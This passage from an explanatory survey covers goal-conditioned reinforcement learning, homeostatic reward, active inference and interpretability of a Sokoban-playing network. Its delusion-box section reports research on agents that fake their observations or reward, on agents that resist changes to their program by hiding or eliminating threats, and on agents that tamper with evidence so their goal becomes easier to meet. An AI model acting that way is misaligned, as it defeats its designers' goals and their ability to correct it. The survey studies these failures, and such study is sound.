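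Bastankhah and colleagues built a version that replaces the neural networks with a table of 16 numbers for each state. The agent in this version already knows where each action leads. They ran it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The states the agent visited most were the least similar to the goal before it had solved the puzzle and the most similar afterwards. They report the same pattern with three, four and five disks. Because the agent explored this way without neural networks, the exploration does not depend on them.

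It does depend on the vectors. When the team instead stored a separate similarity score for every pair of states in a table, the agent needed about 100 times as many samples and still rarely succeeded. The table's scores for the goal cannot change until the agent reaches the goal, because no earlier example includes it. But moving a state's vector changes its similarity to every other state, including the goal.

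The team also ran the table version in a maze of four connected rooms with an imaginary goal, a random vector that matched no real state. The rooms lost their similarity to this goal in the order the agent visited them. Once the agent had covered the whole maze, it wandered at random. Liu and colleagues had earlier given the neural-network version an unreachable goal in a maze. It seemed to head for the goal, got stuck and left a fair number of states unexplored.

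### Changing the similarity by hand

If similarity drives the agent, changing the similarity between states and the goal should change where the agent goes. Bastankhah and colleagues tested this with the neural-network version in the four-room maze. They first moved the agent's starting point close to the goal at various stages of training. The agent went to the nearest region of high similarity, even when a shorter path led straight to the goal. Next, they gave a patch of floor in the top-right room the same vector as the goal. The agent visited that room much more than before, and often detoured to the patch even in trials where it reached the real goal.

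In a safety variant, they gave every state in one room the vector −ψ(g), whose similarity to ψ(g) is −1, the lowest possible. The agent avoided the room during and after training and found other ways to the goal. The team calls these results preliminary. The change also works like a penalty, not a ban, so the agent might still go through the room if that were the only route to the goal, much as the delivery robot ran its battery low when the penalty was small.

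In the bin task, the robot arm also moved towards regions of high similarity, and the similarity of those regions then fell. This fits the explanation, but the team only observed the pattern and did not intervene in this task.

### Whether the agent really has no reward

Liu and colleagues describe their method as working without rewards, which is true in the sense that nobody writes a reward function and the agent never receives a number after an action. But they also point out that, when states are discrete, the agent's objective is equivalent to the usual reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 elsewhere. Whoever picks the goal is therefore also specifying a reward.

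In continuous settings an agent almost never hits a state exactly, so the equivalent reward is based on the probability density of arriving there on the next step:

r(s, a) = (1 − γ) p(sₜ₊₁ = g | sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

This reward defines what counts as success and stays the same throughout training. Similarity to the goal acts as a second reward, which changes as the encoder learns and guides the agent before it has ever succeeded.

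A proof that the agent's behaviour maximises some reward is weak evidence about what is going on inside it, given Rohin Shah's objection to utility functions. The experiments in the four-room maze are better evidence because the team changed the similarity and the agent's route changed with it.

### Learning how far away the goal is

As in the three-block problem, the obvious measure of distance can mislead an agent in a maze, because the goal may be just behind a wall that the agent has to walk around. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) examines contrastive agents in a maze where they must first move away from the goal. With 4 layers, a typical network depth for such agents, the critic's scores mostly followed straight-line distance, but with 64 layers they followed the shape of the maze. The deeper network had learned something like the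 number of remaining moves without being given a solution to the planning problem.

The team trained these agents on a range of goals and measured how many of 1,000 steps they spent near the goal. Deeper networks did 2 to 5 times better than 4-layer networks at moving objects with an arm, over 20 times better in long mazes, and over 50 times better in tasks with a simulated humanoid. The largest ratios are partly due to how badly the shallow networks did, since a 50-fold gain is possible only if the shallow agent spent at most 20 steps near the goal.

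Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself at the target, and with 16 it walked. In a maze with a wall in the way, a 256-layer agent learned to vault over the wall, and performance was still improving at 1,024 layers. Depth helped only if the agent gathered good data. When a deep network learned from the experience of a shallow one, it did about as badly as a shallow learner. The team also found little evidence that depth helps when an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data.

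### Directions and waypoints

The critic may learn the way around a wall, but the policy usually receives the goal as plain coordinates, which give only a straight-line direction through the wall. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) instead gave the policy the direction and distance from the encoder's vector for the current state to its vector for the goal. During training, the agent also aimed for waypoints, which were states it had visited before.

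This agent had a higher success rate than the ordinary contrastive one on seven of nine simulated tasks. In the easiest of three tasks where an arm pushes a cylinder, success rose from 4.4 to 55.4 percent. On a task where a four-legged robot moves a ball, success fell from 22.6 to 12.9 percent, and the team traced this to the waypoints. Reversing the direction given to trained policies confirmed that they use it. In a maze with a wheeled robot, the reversal cut their success rate from 45.8 to 0.2 percent.

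*Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) uses the vectors to plan. Because all vectors have length 1, they lie on a sphere, and the planner places waypoints along the arc from the current state to the goal. If the state and goal are 90 degrees apart, two waypoints would lie at 30 and 60 degrees. This example leaves out a learned rotation that the method also applies. The rotation is there because a dot product is the same in both directions, while some changes are harder to make than to reverse, such as building a tower. In a comparison without the rotation, the agent failed to learn the tasks.

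The planner chooses how many waypoints to use, and the policy aims for the furthest one that the critic rates as reachable. The planner uses fewer waypoints as the agent gets closer to the goal. The plan consists of desired states, and the policy chooses the actions. The waypoints are only vectors, and the planner never computes what the half-built tower should look like.

With this method, an agent learned to build towers of up to eight cubes from scratch, and towers of five when it had to use a gripper. None of the five other methods ever built the five-cube tower with the gripper. With a fixed number of waypoints, the agent made little progress on the eight-cube tower. Some planning-competition problems have hundreds of blocks, but the planner gets a description of every action. So far the method has worked only in simulation, with exact state readings and no camera images.

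### Which details of the target matter

Many different states satisfied the delivery robot's goal. Suppose its owner instead gives it one observed state as the goal, with the parcel and the robot in room 3 and the battery at 57 percent. Taken literally, this goal requires the robot to reproduce all three conditions. Nothing in the observation indicates that the parcel's position matters, that the robot's own position doesn't, or that a battery level of 80 percent would be just as good.

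Designers usually deal with this by choosing which parts of the state count. Swaminathan and colleagues use a fixed function that picks out the relevant coordinates, so the goal in their pushing tasks is only the object's position. This would remove the robot's position from the owner's goal, but it would not solve the problem with the battery charge. If the charge counts, the target is exactly 57 percent, and if it doesn't, the robot may arrive with an empty battery. The designer also decides how close to the target counts as success.

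The encoder also has an influence, because it learns whichever details help to match states with their pasts. Bastankhah and colleagues added an irrelevant coordinate to their maze, which the agent could change freely but which was zero at both the start and the goal. Their agent visited about 40 percent of the enlarged space, compared with 65 percent for an agent that also earned rewards for novelty. So it wasted less effort on the extra coordinate, even though nobody had marked it as irrelevant. But an encoder may also represent details that help with prediction and don't matter to the user, such as battery charge, which falls steadily as the robot moves.

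A target state also doesn't specify how the agent should reach it. In the bin task, Liu and colleagues trained several agents that differed only in their random starting values. One learned to push the block against the wall of the bin and flick it across, while another picked it up and dropped it gently. Both methods achieve the goal, but the second would be much better for a fragile block.

A single state also can't express a choice, such as charging at either of two chargers. Bastankhah and colleagues tried combining two goals by adding their vectors, weighted by importance. With equal weights, the agent reached both goals about equally often, and in many trials it went back and forth between them. This makes sense if visiting both is worthwhile, but it would waste time for a robot that needs only one charger.

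Finally, a target state doesn't specify whether the agent should stay there. The formal objective favours staying because it counts every step at the goal, but researchers often count a trial as a success after a single visit. In one of the harder pushing tasks, Swaminathan and colleagues compared their agent with a version trained without waypoints. The version without waypoints reached the goal in 69 percent of trials and, after first reaching it, spent 39 percent of the remaining steps there. Their agent reached the goal in only 48 percent of trials but was better at keeping the object in place, spending 66 percent of the remaining steps there.

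## Agents whose goals concern their own states: set points and the delusion box

The block-stacking arm and the robot with the peg had goals about objects outside themselves. An animal looking for food is also trying to correct something inside itself. Designers can give artificial agents goals of this kind by choosing a set point for an internal variable or by specifying which observations the agent prefers to receive. But an agent with such a goal may find it easier to change its readings than to change the world.

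### Reward as movement towards a set point

Reinforcement learning usually takes the reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the needs of the body. They describe an animal by internal variables such as glucose and temperature, each with a set point. The animal's drive D measures how far it is from its set points:

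D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here H is the whole internal state, hᵢ is the current value of variable i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m are constants. If eating or drinking changes the internal state from H to H + K, the reward is the reduction in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose energy is the only variable, its set point is 100, and n = m = 1. Eating adds 10. At level 80, eating reduces the distance to the set point from 20 to 10, so the reward is 10. At 95, eating takes the agent from 5 below the set point to 5 above it, so the reward is 0. At 100, the reward is −10. If food gave a fixed reward instead, the agent would always have a reason to keep eating.

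In this simple version, food is worth as much at level 60 as at level 80. To make it worth more to a hungrier animal, Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, food earns 300 at level 80 and 700 at level 60. The value of food now also depends on the agent's other needs. If the agent at level 80 is also 30 points short of water, food earns only about 79, because thirst accounts for most of its drive. This fits experiments in which hunger inhibited sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduced animals' appetite for phosphorus.

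The agent also has to discount future rewards. Suppose it is at level 90, again with n = m = 1, and is going to eat and to take a walk that costs 10. If it eats first, it earns 10 and then −10. If it walks first, it earns −10 and then 10. Both total zero, although walking first takes it down to 80. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, eating first earns 1 and walking first −1. In general, if Dₜ is the drive at step t,

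Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁

The left side is the agent's discounted reward. D₀ is fixed, so when γ is below 1 the agent can increase its reward only by reducing its discounted drive. Without discounting, only the first and last drive levels affect the total, so the agent could nearly starve in between without losing reward.

An agent with a set point can also act before its state deviates from that point. In one experiment, animals received a cue each day, followed shortly by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature after each injection became smaller. On the ninth day the cue came without ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent also learned to warm itself at the cue, because this reduced its total deviation from the set point over the following day.

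In the model, animals estimate the effect of food from its taste and smell because digestion is slow. This would explain why thirsty animals learned to press a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. It would also explain why animals like saccharin, which has no calories. Because the reward depends on the estimate and not on the energy the animal actually gets, an animal with plenty of saccharin could keep earning reward while it starved.

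### Active inference: a goal as a preferred set of observations

Keramati and Gutkin also suggest interpreting the drive in terms of probability. If the probability of finding an animal in state H is proportional to e^(−D(H)), then D(H) equals −ln p(H) plus a constant. Information theorists call −ln p the surprise of an event with probability p, so an animal far from its set points is in a surprising state for its species. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle proposes that all organisms act to keep their surprise low.

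Active inference is the theory of behaviour based on this principle. Instead of a reward, the agent has a prior preference C, a probability distribution over observations that assigns the highest probability to the preferred ones. In effect, the agent predicts that it will observe what it prefers, then acts to make the prediction true.

To choose a plan π (a "policy" in this literature), the agent computes its expected free energy G, where lower is better. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives G as the sum of two terms, risk and ambiguity:

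G(π) = Σₒ Q(o | π) ln [Q(o | π) / C(o)] + Σₛ Q(s | π) H[P(o | s)]

Q(o | π) and Q(s | π) are the probabilities of observation o and state s that the agent predicts under the plan, and P(o | s) is the probability of observing o in state s. The first sum is the risk, which is zero when the predicted observations match the preferred ones exactly. The second sum is the ambiguity, where the entropy H measures how uncertain the observation would be even if the agent knew the state.

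Suppose a robot with a low battery can go to one of three charging docks or stay where it is. Each dock has a light that should be green if the dock is charging and red if it isn't. The robot's preference C gives green a probability of 0.9 and red 0.1. The first dock works four times out of five and has an accurate light. The second has a broken light, which is green four times out of five whether or not the dock is charging. The third always works and has an accurate light. If the robot stays where it is, it is certain to see a red light.

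| Plan | Chance of green | Risk | Ambiguity | G | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock that works four times in five | 80% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 38% |
| Dock with the broken light | 80% | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 23% |
| Dock that always works | 100% | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 35% |
| Stay put | 0% | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | 4% |

The last column applies a softmax to −G, as in *Normative active inference* (2025). The robot avoids the broken light because it would learn nothing from it. More oddly, it slightly prefers the dock that sometimes fails to the one that always works. This is because C is a distribution to match, and by the risk term's measure, 80 percent green is closer to C's 90 percent than 100 percent is.

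### Whether this is reward under another name

One objection to active inference is that a preference is just a reward written as a probability. To test this, we can start from a reward r(o) for each observation and make C(o) proportional to exp(βr(o)), where β sets how strong the preference is. The formula for G then becomes

G(π) = constant − β × (expected reward) − (expected information gain)

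The information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about the state from its observation. So the objection is right that the preference does the same job as a reward, but active inference adds a bonus for information, and β sets how much reward the agent will give up for it. Raising the robot's preference for green from 90 to 99 percent removes the odd result, because G falls to 0.01 for the dock that always works and rises to 0.43 for the one that sometimes fails.

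According to *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), special cases of expected free energy include choosing the most informative experiment and ordinary decision theory. Active inference is therefore a convenient way to combine curiosity with other goals, but someone, or evolution, must still supply the preferences.

### The dark-room objection

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses, in the form of a conversation, the objection that organisms that act to avoid surprise could simply find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model of the world. A dark room is surprising to an animal whose model predicts a varied life, so the animal leaves, while animals that have evolved to live in caves stay. Similarly, the robot's option of staying put has a perfectly predictable result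 but by far the worst score.

In the same conversation, Thornton worries that the principle is true by definition if the agent may have any model at all. Friston accepts that the principle contains a deliberate tautology, and compares it to the idea that organisms exist because they are fit.

Sun and Firestone (2020) think this makes the theory empty. In *The Dark Room Problem*, they compare it to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it rewarding. Noam Chomsky had objected that this kind of explanation fits any behaviour. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay, one could equally say that they dance because they predict that they won't stand still. Sun and Firestone also quote the philosopher Colin Klein's prediction for someone in the room, "I will get more and more hungry, and then die", to show that hunger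 is easy to predict and so doesn't solve the problem.

They also point out that there are two ways to fix a false prediction. A thirsty agent that predicts it will drink can find water or stop predicting that it will drink. *Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) replies that goals are predictions with high precision, which means the agent gives them a lot of weight. Some, such as those about bodily needs, are innate, and others come from habit or from other people. The ranking of these predictions isn't fixed, so a hunger striker's convictions can outweigh the prediction of eating. This reply distinguishes goals from ordinary predictions, but it replaces desire with precision as the explanation, and why some predictions have such high precision still has to be explained.

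In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) reply instead that an agent that wants to avoid surprise in the long run will leave the room to explore, because it needs to learn about its surroundings. For example, if the robot had no preference between green and red, G would be 0.19 for the dock that works four times in five and 0.69 for every other option, including staying put. That dock would be its most likely choice, at about 35 percent, but only because going there would show whether the dock works. Seth and colleagues concede that curiosity may not explain riding rollercoasters or reading poetry. They regard the free-energy principle as a framework for producing testable models, not as a testable hypothesis itself.

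Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, argues that some actions have nothing to do with making an animal's observations more predictable. A male funnel-web spider can live safely in its den for years but must go out into an unpredictable world to mate. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and never detect whether the timing was right. One could still include mating or spawning on time among the animal's preferences, but then natural selection explains the behaviour, and the avoidance of surprise adds little.

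For an artificial agent, the dark room is mostly a design problem, because a designer can write preferences that make the agent leave. But *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that for an AI agent that maximises an internal reward, any state in which that reward is high is the equivalent of a dark room. That state may be quite different from the one a person had in mind.

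### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study agents that can rewrite their own observations. Each idealised agent considers every computable environment that fits its experience, which no real computer could do, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Observations pass through a device called the delusion box before they reach the agent. The box initially changes nothing, but as part of each action the agent writes a program for it, which can replace the true observation with any other. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ in what gives them utility.

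The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of its observation, so it will program the delusion box to show a reward of 1 forever. The agent isn't sure at first that the box exists, but it will use the box once the probability P that the box exists is greater than 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner, where r̄ is the average reward it expects without the box. Above this threshold, the least it can expect with the box, P, is greater than the most it can expect without it, Pr̄ + (1 − P). The threshold is 67 percent if r̄ is 0.5 and 91 percent if r̄ is 0.9.

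The goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations pass a test for having reached the goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. It will use the delusion box to show itself the shortest series of observations that passes. If that series takes 3 steps and actually reaching the goal takes 10, the agent will use the box once it thinks the chance that the box exists is more than 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8 percent.

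The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for every observation it predicts correctly. It will have the delusion box produce a simple, repetitive sequence, which, like a dark room, is easy to predict.

The knowledge-seeking agent gets utility for ruling out possible environments. It learns nothing about the world outside the delusion box from observations it has written itself, so it won't use the box consistently. A goal about the agent's own condition, such as its knowledge, therefore doesn't always lead to self-deception.

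An agent that uses the delusion box can still be dangerous. In a second set of cases, the environment can change the agent's program. Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which gets utility only as long as its program stays the same, so the original program is a kind of set point. They argue that, under certain conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like the survival agent, because the box already gives it maximum reward and the only remaining threat is a change to the program that operates the box. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

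Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments" and do not fully prove all of them. They also assume that the agent understands the box well enough to use it. An agent that had never discovered how to alter its observations would behave as its designer intended.

### Goals about a modelled environment

As a remedy, Hibbard (2011) proposes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the agent first learn a model of the environment from its past observations and actions, then compute utility from the states in that model. Hibbard gives the example of an owner who cares about dogs that are out of sight in the kitchen. The owner uses a mental model to judge that the dogs are happy, and so has a reason to avoid anything that would make that model inaccurate.

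In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, the agent must guess the next value of a switch. The switch takes a random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. An agent that watches the switch will guess right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average utility of 0.875. If the agent uses a delusion box, it loses track of the switch and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves the box off. This result depends on a utility function that compares the guess with the switch's value in the agent's model. If the function compared the guess with the agent's observation instead, the agent could make the box repeat the guess and score 1 every time.

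STRIPS already had a goal of this kind, such as that block A is on block B. Covering the camera would not add that fact to its description of the world. Programmers had written that description and the effects of every action, whereas Hibbard's agent has to learn its model, so the designer must state the goal before the model exists. For example, if the goal is that "John Smith" should be healthy, the agent must find something in its model that matches John Smith and something that matches his health. It may find no match, or several.

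The model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this, but argues that agents with bad models have simpler problems than self-deception. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair. The agent avoids the box because it needs new observations to stay informed, so it would lose nothing by using the box in a fully deterministic environment that it has already learned. Hibbard also gives only two examples and no general proof.

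A more serious difficulty arises when the agent has to learn its goal. According to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an agent with a suitable utility function over the true state has no incentive to deceive itself. But if it is unsure which utility function is correct, it may tamper with the evidence so that one that is easier to satisfy seems correct. For instance, a robot that learns its tasks from a person's instructions might arrange to hear only easy ones.

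Hibbard also proves that such an agent will not choose to rewrite its utility function, because it judges any rewrite by its current function. The proof assumes that nothing in the environment can read or change the agent's program. Ring and Orseau drop this assumption in their second set of cases.

### Four things a goal can be about

An agent's goal can concern its environment, its observations, its internal states or its actions. We could describe all four kinds of goal for the delivery robot as "deliver the parcel", but each allows different shortcuts.

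| The goal concerns | The robot's version | A shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | The parcel is in room 3 | None, if the robot's model is accurate |
| Observations | The camera shows the parcel in room 3 | Hold a photograph in front of the camera |
| Internal states | The robot's memory contains "delivered" | Edit the memory |
| Actions | The robot performs "put down" | Put the parcel down anywhere |

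Researchers call both the photograph and the edited memory "wireheading", after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate their own brains through a wire. An agent whose goal concerns its memory might use either trick, since a photograph would also change what it remembers, but an agent whose goal concerns its observations would usually have no reason to edit its memory.

Hibbard's agent seems to fall between two rows because it computes utility from an internal model. Which row it belongs in depends on how it evaluates a plan to edit that model to contain happy dogs. If its goal is for the dogs to be well, it will predict that the edit does nothing for them, but if its goal is for the model to contain happy dogs, the edit fully achieves it.

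It also matters where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. A robot's battery is inside its body but outside its control program. If the robot's goal concerns the charge itself, the battery belongs to the environment in this scheme, and tampering with the gauge won't help. Tampering is enough if the goal concerns the gauge's reading. An animal's energy level is like the charge in this respect, and its sense of taste is like the gauge. An agent with a set point is therefore safe from self-deception only if its goal concerns the variable itself rather than its estimate of the variable. The physical world has no sharp line between agent and environment, so a designer can't rely on the agent always drawing the boundary in the same place.

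Behaviour usually doesn't reveal which kind of goal an agent has. A thermostat could be trying to keep a room at 20 degrees, to get a reading of 20 from its sensor, or to turn on the heating whenever the reading is low. An agent that doesn't know it can fool its camera will carry the parcel to room 3 whether its goal concerns the parcel or the picture. In very simple worlds, behaviour can rule out some goals. If the whole environment is a single switch and an agent keeps flipping it, the agent can't be acting to keep the switch in one position, though its goal might not concern the switch at all.

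### Goals as predictions about oneself

A 2026 proposal places an embedded agent's goals in its model of itself. An embedded agent is part of the world it models, and its beliefs about the world include beliefs about itself and what it will do. Its goals are the events that this self-model predicts will probably happen, but only if the agent acts to bring them about. If the delivery robot expects the sun to rise and the parcel to be in room 3 by noon, only the parcel's arrival is a goal, because the sun will rise whatever the robot does.

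Like Ngo's goal-models, this definition puts beliefs and goals in the same form. It also separates goals from other predictions without using precision. It covers set points as well as goals about parcels, since the battery will stay above 20 percent only if the robot charges it. It may also explain why changing a goal can feel like changing one's mind about what sort of agent one is.

However, the definition counts too many things as goals. The robot may also predict that the trip will wear down its wheels. This is likely and depends on the robot's actions, but it is a side effect. A person can likewise expect to lose their temper at a meeting without having that as a goal. The definition also leaves out goals that the agent doesn't expect to reach. Someone can train for years to win an Olympic medal while believing that they probably won't.

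The proposal also doesn't explain how a prediction leads to action. Nothing in the definition prevents Sun and Firestone's thirsty agent from dropping the prediction that it will drink. The definition doesn't keep an agent out of the delusion box either, because "my reward will read 1" can be a goal just as "the parcel will be in room 3" can, if the agent expects to make it true.

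## A Sokoban network that learned to plan on its own

An agent trained by reinforcement learning might act as if it were planning like STRIPS while only following a long list of learned rules. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a neural network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They found that it forms, revises and follows plans, although it was given neither a planner nor an explicit world model.

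### The game and the network

Sokoban is played on a grid, here 8 by 8 squares, with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, pushes a box by walking into it, and wins by getting every box onto a target. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so one careless move can make a level impossible. For example, a box pushed into a corner can't be moved again.

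Arthur Guez and colleagues designed this type of network in 2019. It has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network updates a square's numbers mainly from those of the same square and its neighbours. It runs all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The numbers carry over from one move to the next, which makes the network recurrent. The design gives the network a natural place to store information about each square, but it doesn't refer to boxes or routes.

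Bush and colleagues trained the network for 250 million steps of play. It earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing a level, and it lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. After training, it solved 97.3 percent of levels it had not seen.

### Three conditions for planning

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. An agent that always followed the first route it came up with would fail the second condition. The third condition rules out cases like Li and colleagues' hypothetical network, which contains a perfect map that it never uses.

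To look for plans, the team trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the player would next enter it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square. For comparison, other probes received only information about what was on the square, such as a wall or a box.

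The team scored the probes by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a probe finds most cases of an answer and is rarely wrong when it gives that answer. Because "never" is right for most squares, they averaged the F1 scores of the five answers. A probe that always answered "never" would therefore score only about 0.2.

| What the probe predicts | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | From the square's contents |
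|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which the player enters | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Direction in which a box leaves | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

Giving the probes the eight surrounding squares as well roughly doubled the comparison scores but raised the network's scores by less than 0.1. The network therefore stores most of this information about each square at that square.

The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The team also tested whether the network stores a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". Probes for the action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than probes given just the board. The plan is more like a map with marked routes, and it often doesn't specify which route the player will take first.

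### How the plans grow and change

Bush and colleagues watched the plans form by reading the probes after every tick. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once, until they met. This is an efficient way to search in Sokoban, where both ends of each route are visible from the start.

In one level, the plan at first sent a box down a short corridor to the nearest target. This could not work, because the box would have blocked the corridor and the player could not have got behind it to push. Within a few ticks, the plan changed to a longer route. In other levels, the plan at first sent two boxes to the same target, then sent one of them elsewhere. When the team added a wall across a planned route, the network found a way around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in some levels but not in others.

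These are selected examples, and a plan could improve without the network predicting that the old one would fail. A test with corridors gives stronger evidence. The player starts next to a box, with a target just beyond it at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box onto this target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor, which has another box and target at the far end. The team made the player stand still for up to five steps before its first move, which gave the network three extra ticks per step. To solve at least half the levels, the network needed no extra steps for corridors of length 2, one for length 6, two for length 10 and three for length 14. The probes showed a path growing back from the far end of the corridor. When the path reached the entrance, the plan changed to pushing the first box out of the way.

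Extra time also helps in ordinary levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another network of the same design and found that six such steps raised its success rate by 4.7 percent. Without them, it sometimes pushed the first box too early and made the level impossible. The network often walked in circles, and its plans changed 60 percent faster while it did. When they penalized standing still less than walking, it sometimes stood still instead of circling. This suggests that the circling was a way of getting more time to compute.

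### Changing the plan

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built two sets of levels, all with a short and a long route to the solution. In one set, the player had to walk to another part of the board, and in the other it had to push a box to a target. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size.

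| Success rate (percent) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, probe's patterns | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Walking, random patterns | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Pushing a box, probe's patterns | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Pushing a box, random patterns | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their success varied a lot between sets. The result is clearest for box pushes in layer 3, where random patterns almost never worked. The probes also showed that the plan itself had switched to the long route.

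Taufeeque and colleagues got weaker results on difficult ordinary levels. Their interventions on box directions had the intended effect 49 percent of the time, or 82.5 percent if any of the three alternative directions counted as a success. Interventions on the player's direction worked only 7 percent of the time, or 21 percent by the looser measure. One likely reason is that the player's planned path matters only while the player isn't pushing a box, and Bush and colleagues had designed their walking levels around that case. Box interventions tended to fail when the new direction would have trapped the box. The network may have been rejecting a bad plan, but the failures could also have occurred because the team changed the plan at only one square and left the rest of it unchanged.

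### Path channels and plan extension kernels

Probes show that a plan is present but not how the network builds it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the network from the 2024 study does this. Each layer stores 32 numbers per square, which can be viewed as 32 maps of the board, called channels. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 carry the plan. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means the player will push a box right from there.

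When the team erased what these path channels had carried over from the previous step, the network solved 58 percent fewer levels. Doing this to the other 37 channels reduced the number solved by 10.5 percent. The number of channels explains only part of the difference, because doing this to 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the number solved by 41 percent.

The network extends its plans using kernels, which are small grids of weights that compute a square's new value from the values around it. Suppose a row has a box on square 3 and a target on square 7. The network first activates "box right" at square 3, where the first push would happen, and at square 6, where the last one would. A forward kernel then activates square 4, because a box pushed right from 3 ends up there. A backward kernel activates square 5, because a box that is to be pushed right from 6 must first get to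 6. The route is now complete. (The real network uses several channels for each direction and can extend a route by more than one square per tick.)

Weaker kernels extend a route around corners, so the network turns mainly when it can't go straight. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and weaken it until another route replaces it. To test this, the team made the values at some walls positive, and the network planned a route straight through them.

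If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins. Separate long-term channels hold plans for later. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, these channels store the second push until the first box has passed, so the network tracks some of the order of its moves. Another group of channels picks out the planned direction at the player's square. Interventions on these channels changed the next move about 99 percent of the time.

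The kernels contain part of a world model in the predictive sense, because their weights encode where a box ends up after a push. They also provide evidence for the second condition for planning, that the network evaluates its plans, where the evidence had been weakest. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network gives each plan an overall value, and concluded with low confidence that it does not compare several complete plans and choose the best. The later account explains how the network can plan without doing this. It weakens blocked routes and compares competing directions one square at a time. It usually prefers short routes because they connect first, although the strength of a route doesn't reflect its length. The network therefore evaluates its plans mostly by whether they are feasible.

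The account is incomplete, since the team could not interpret 21 of the channels. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks of this design. When they multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on small boards. Bush and colleagues also found preliminary evidence of planning in a common type of network without recurrence, but it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

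### A theorem about agents with many goals

The Sokoban studies analyzed the internals of particular networks. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead proves a result about all agents that can reach a wide enough range of goals. The paper defines a world model as an estimate, for every state s and action a, of the probability P that the next state will be s′.

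The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent always knows the current state, takes a goal as input and doesn't choose its actions at random. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

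The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a parcel on 70 percent of attempts, and we want to learn this number just by watching the robot choose. We offer it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- turn left first, then make ten attempts, of which at most r succeed
- turn right first, then make ten attempts, of which more than r succeed

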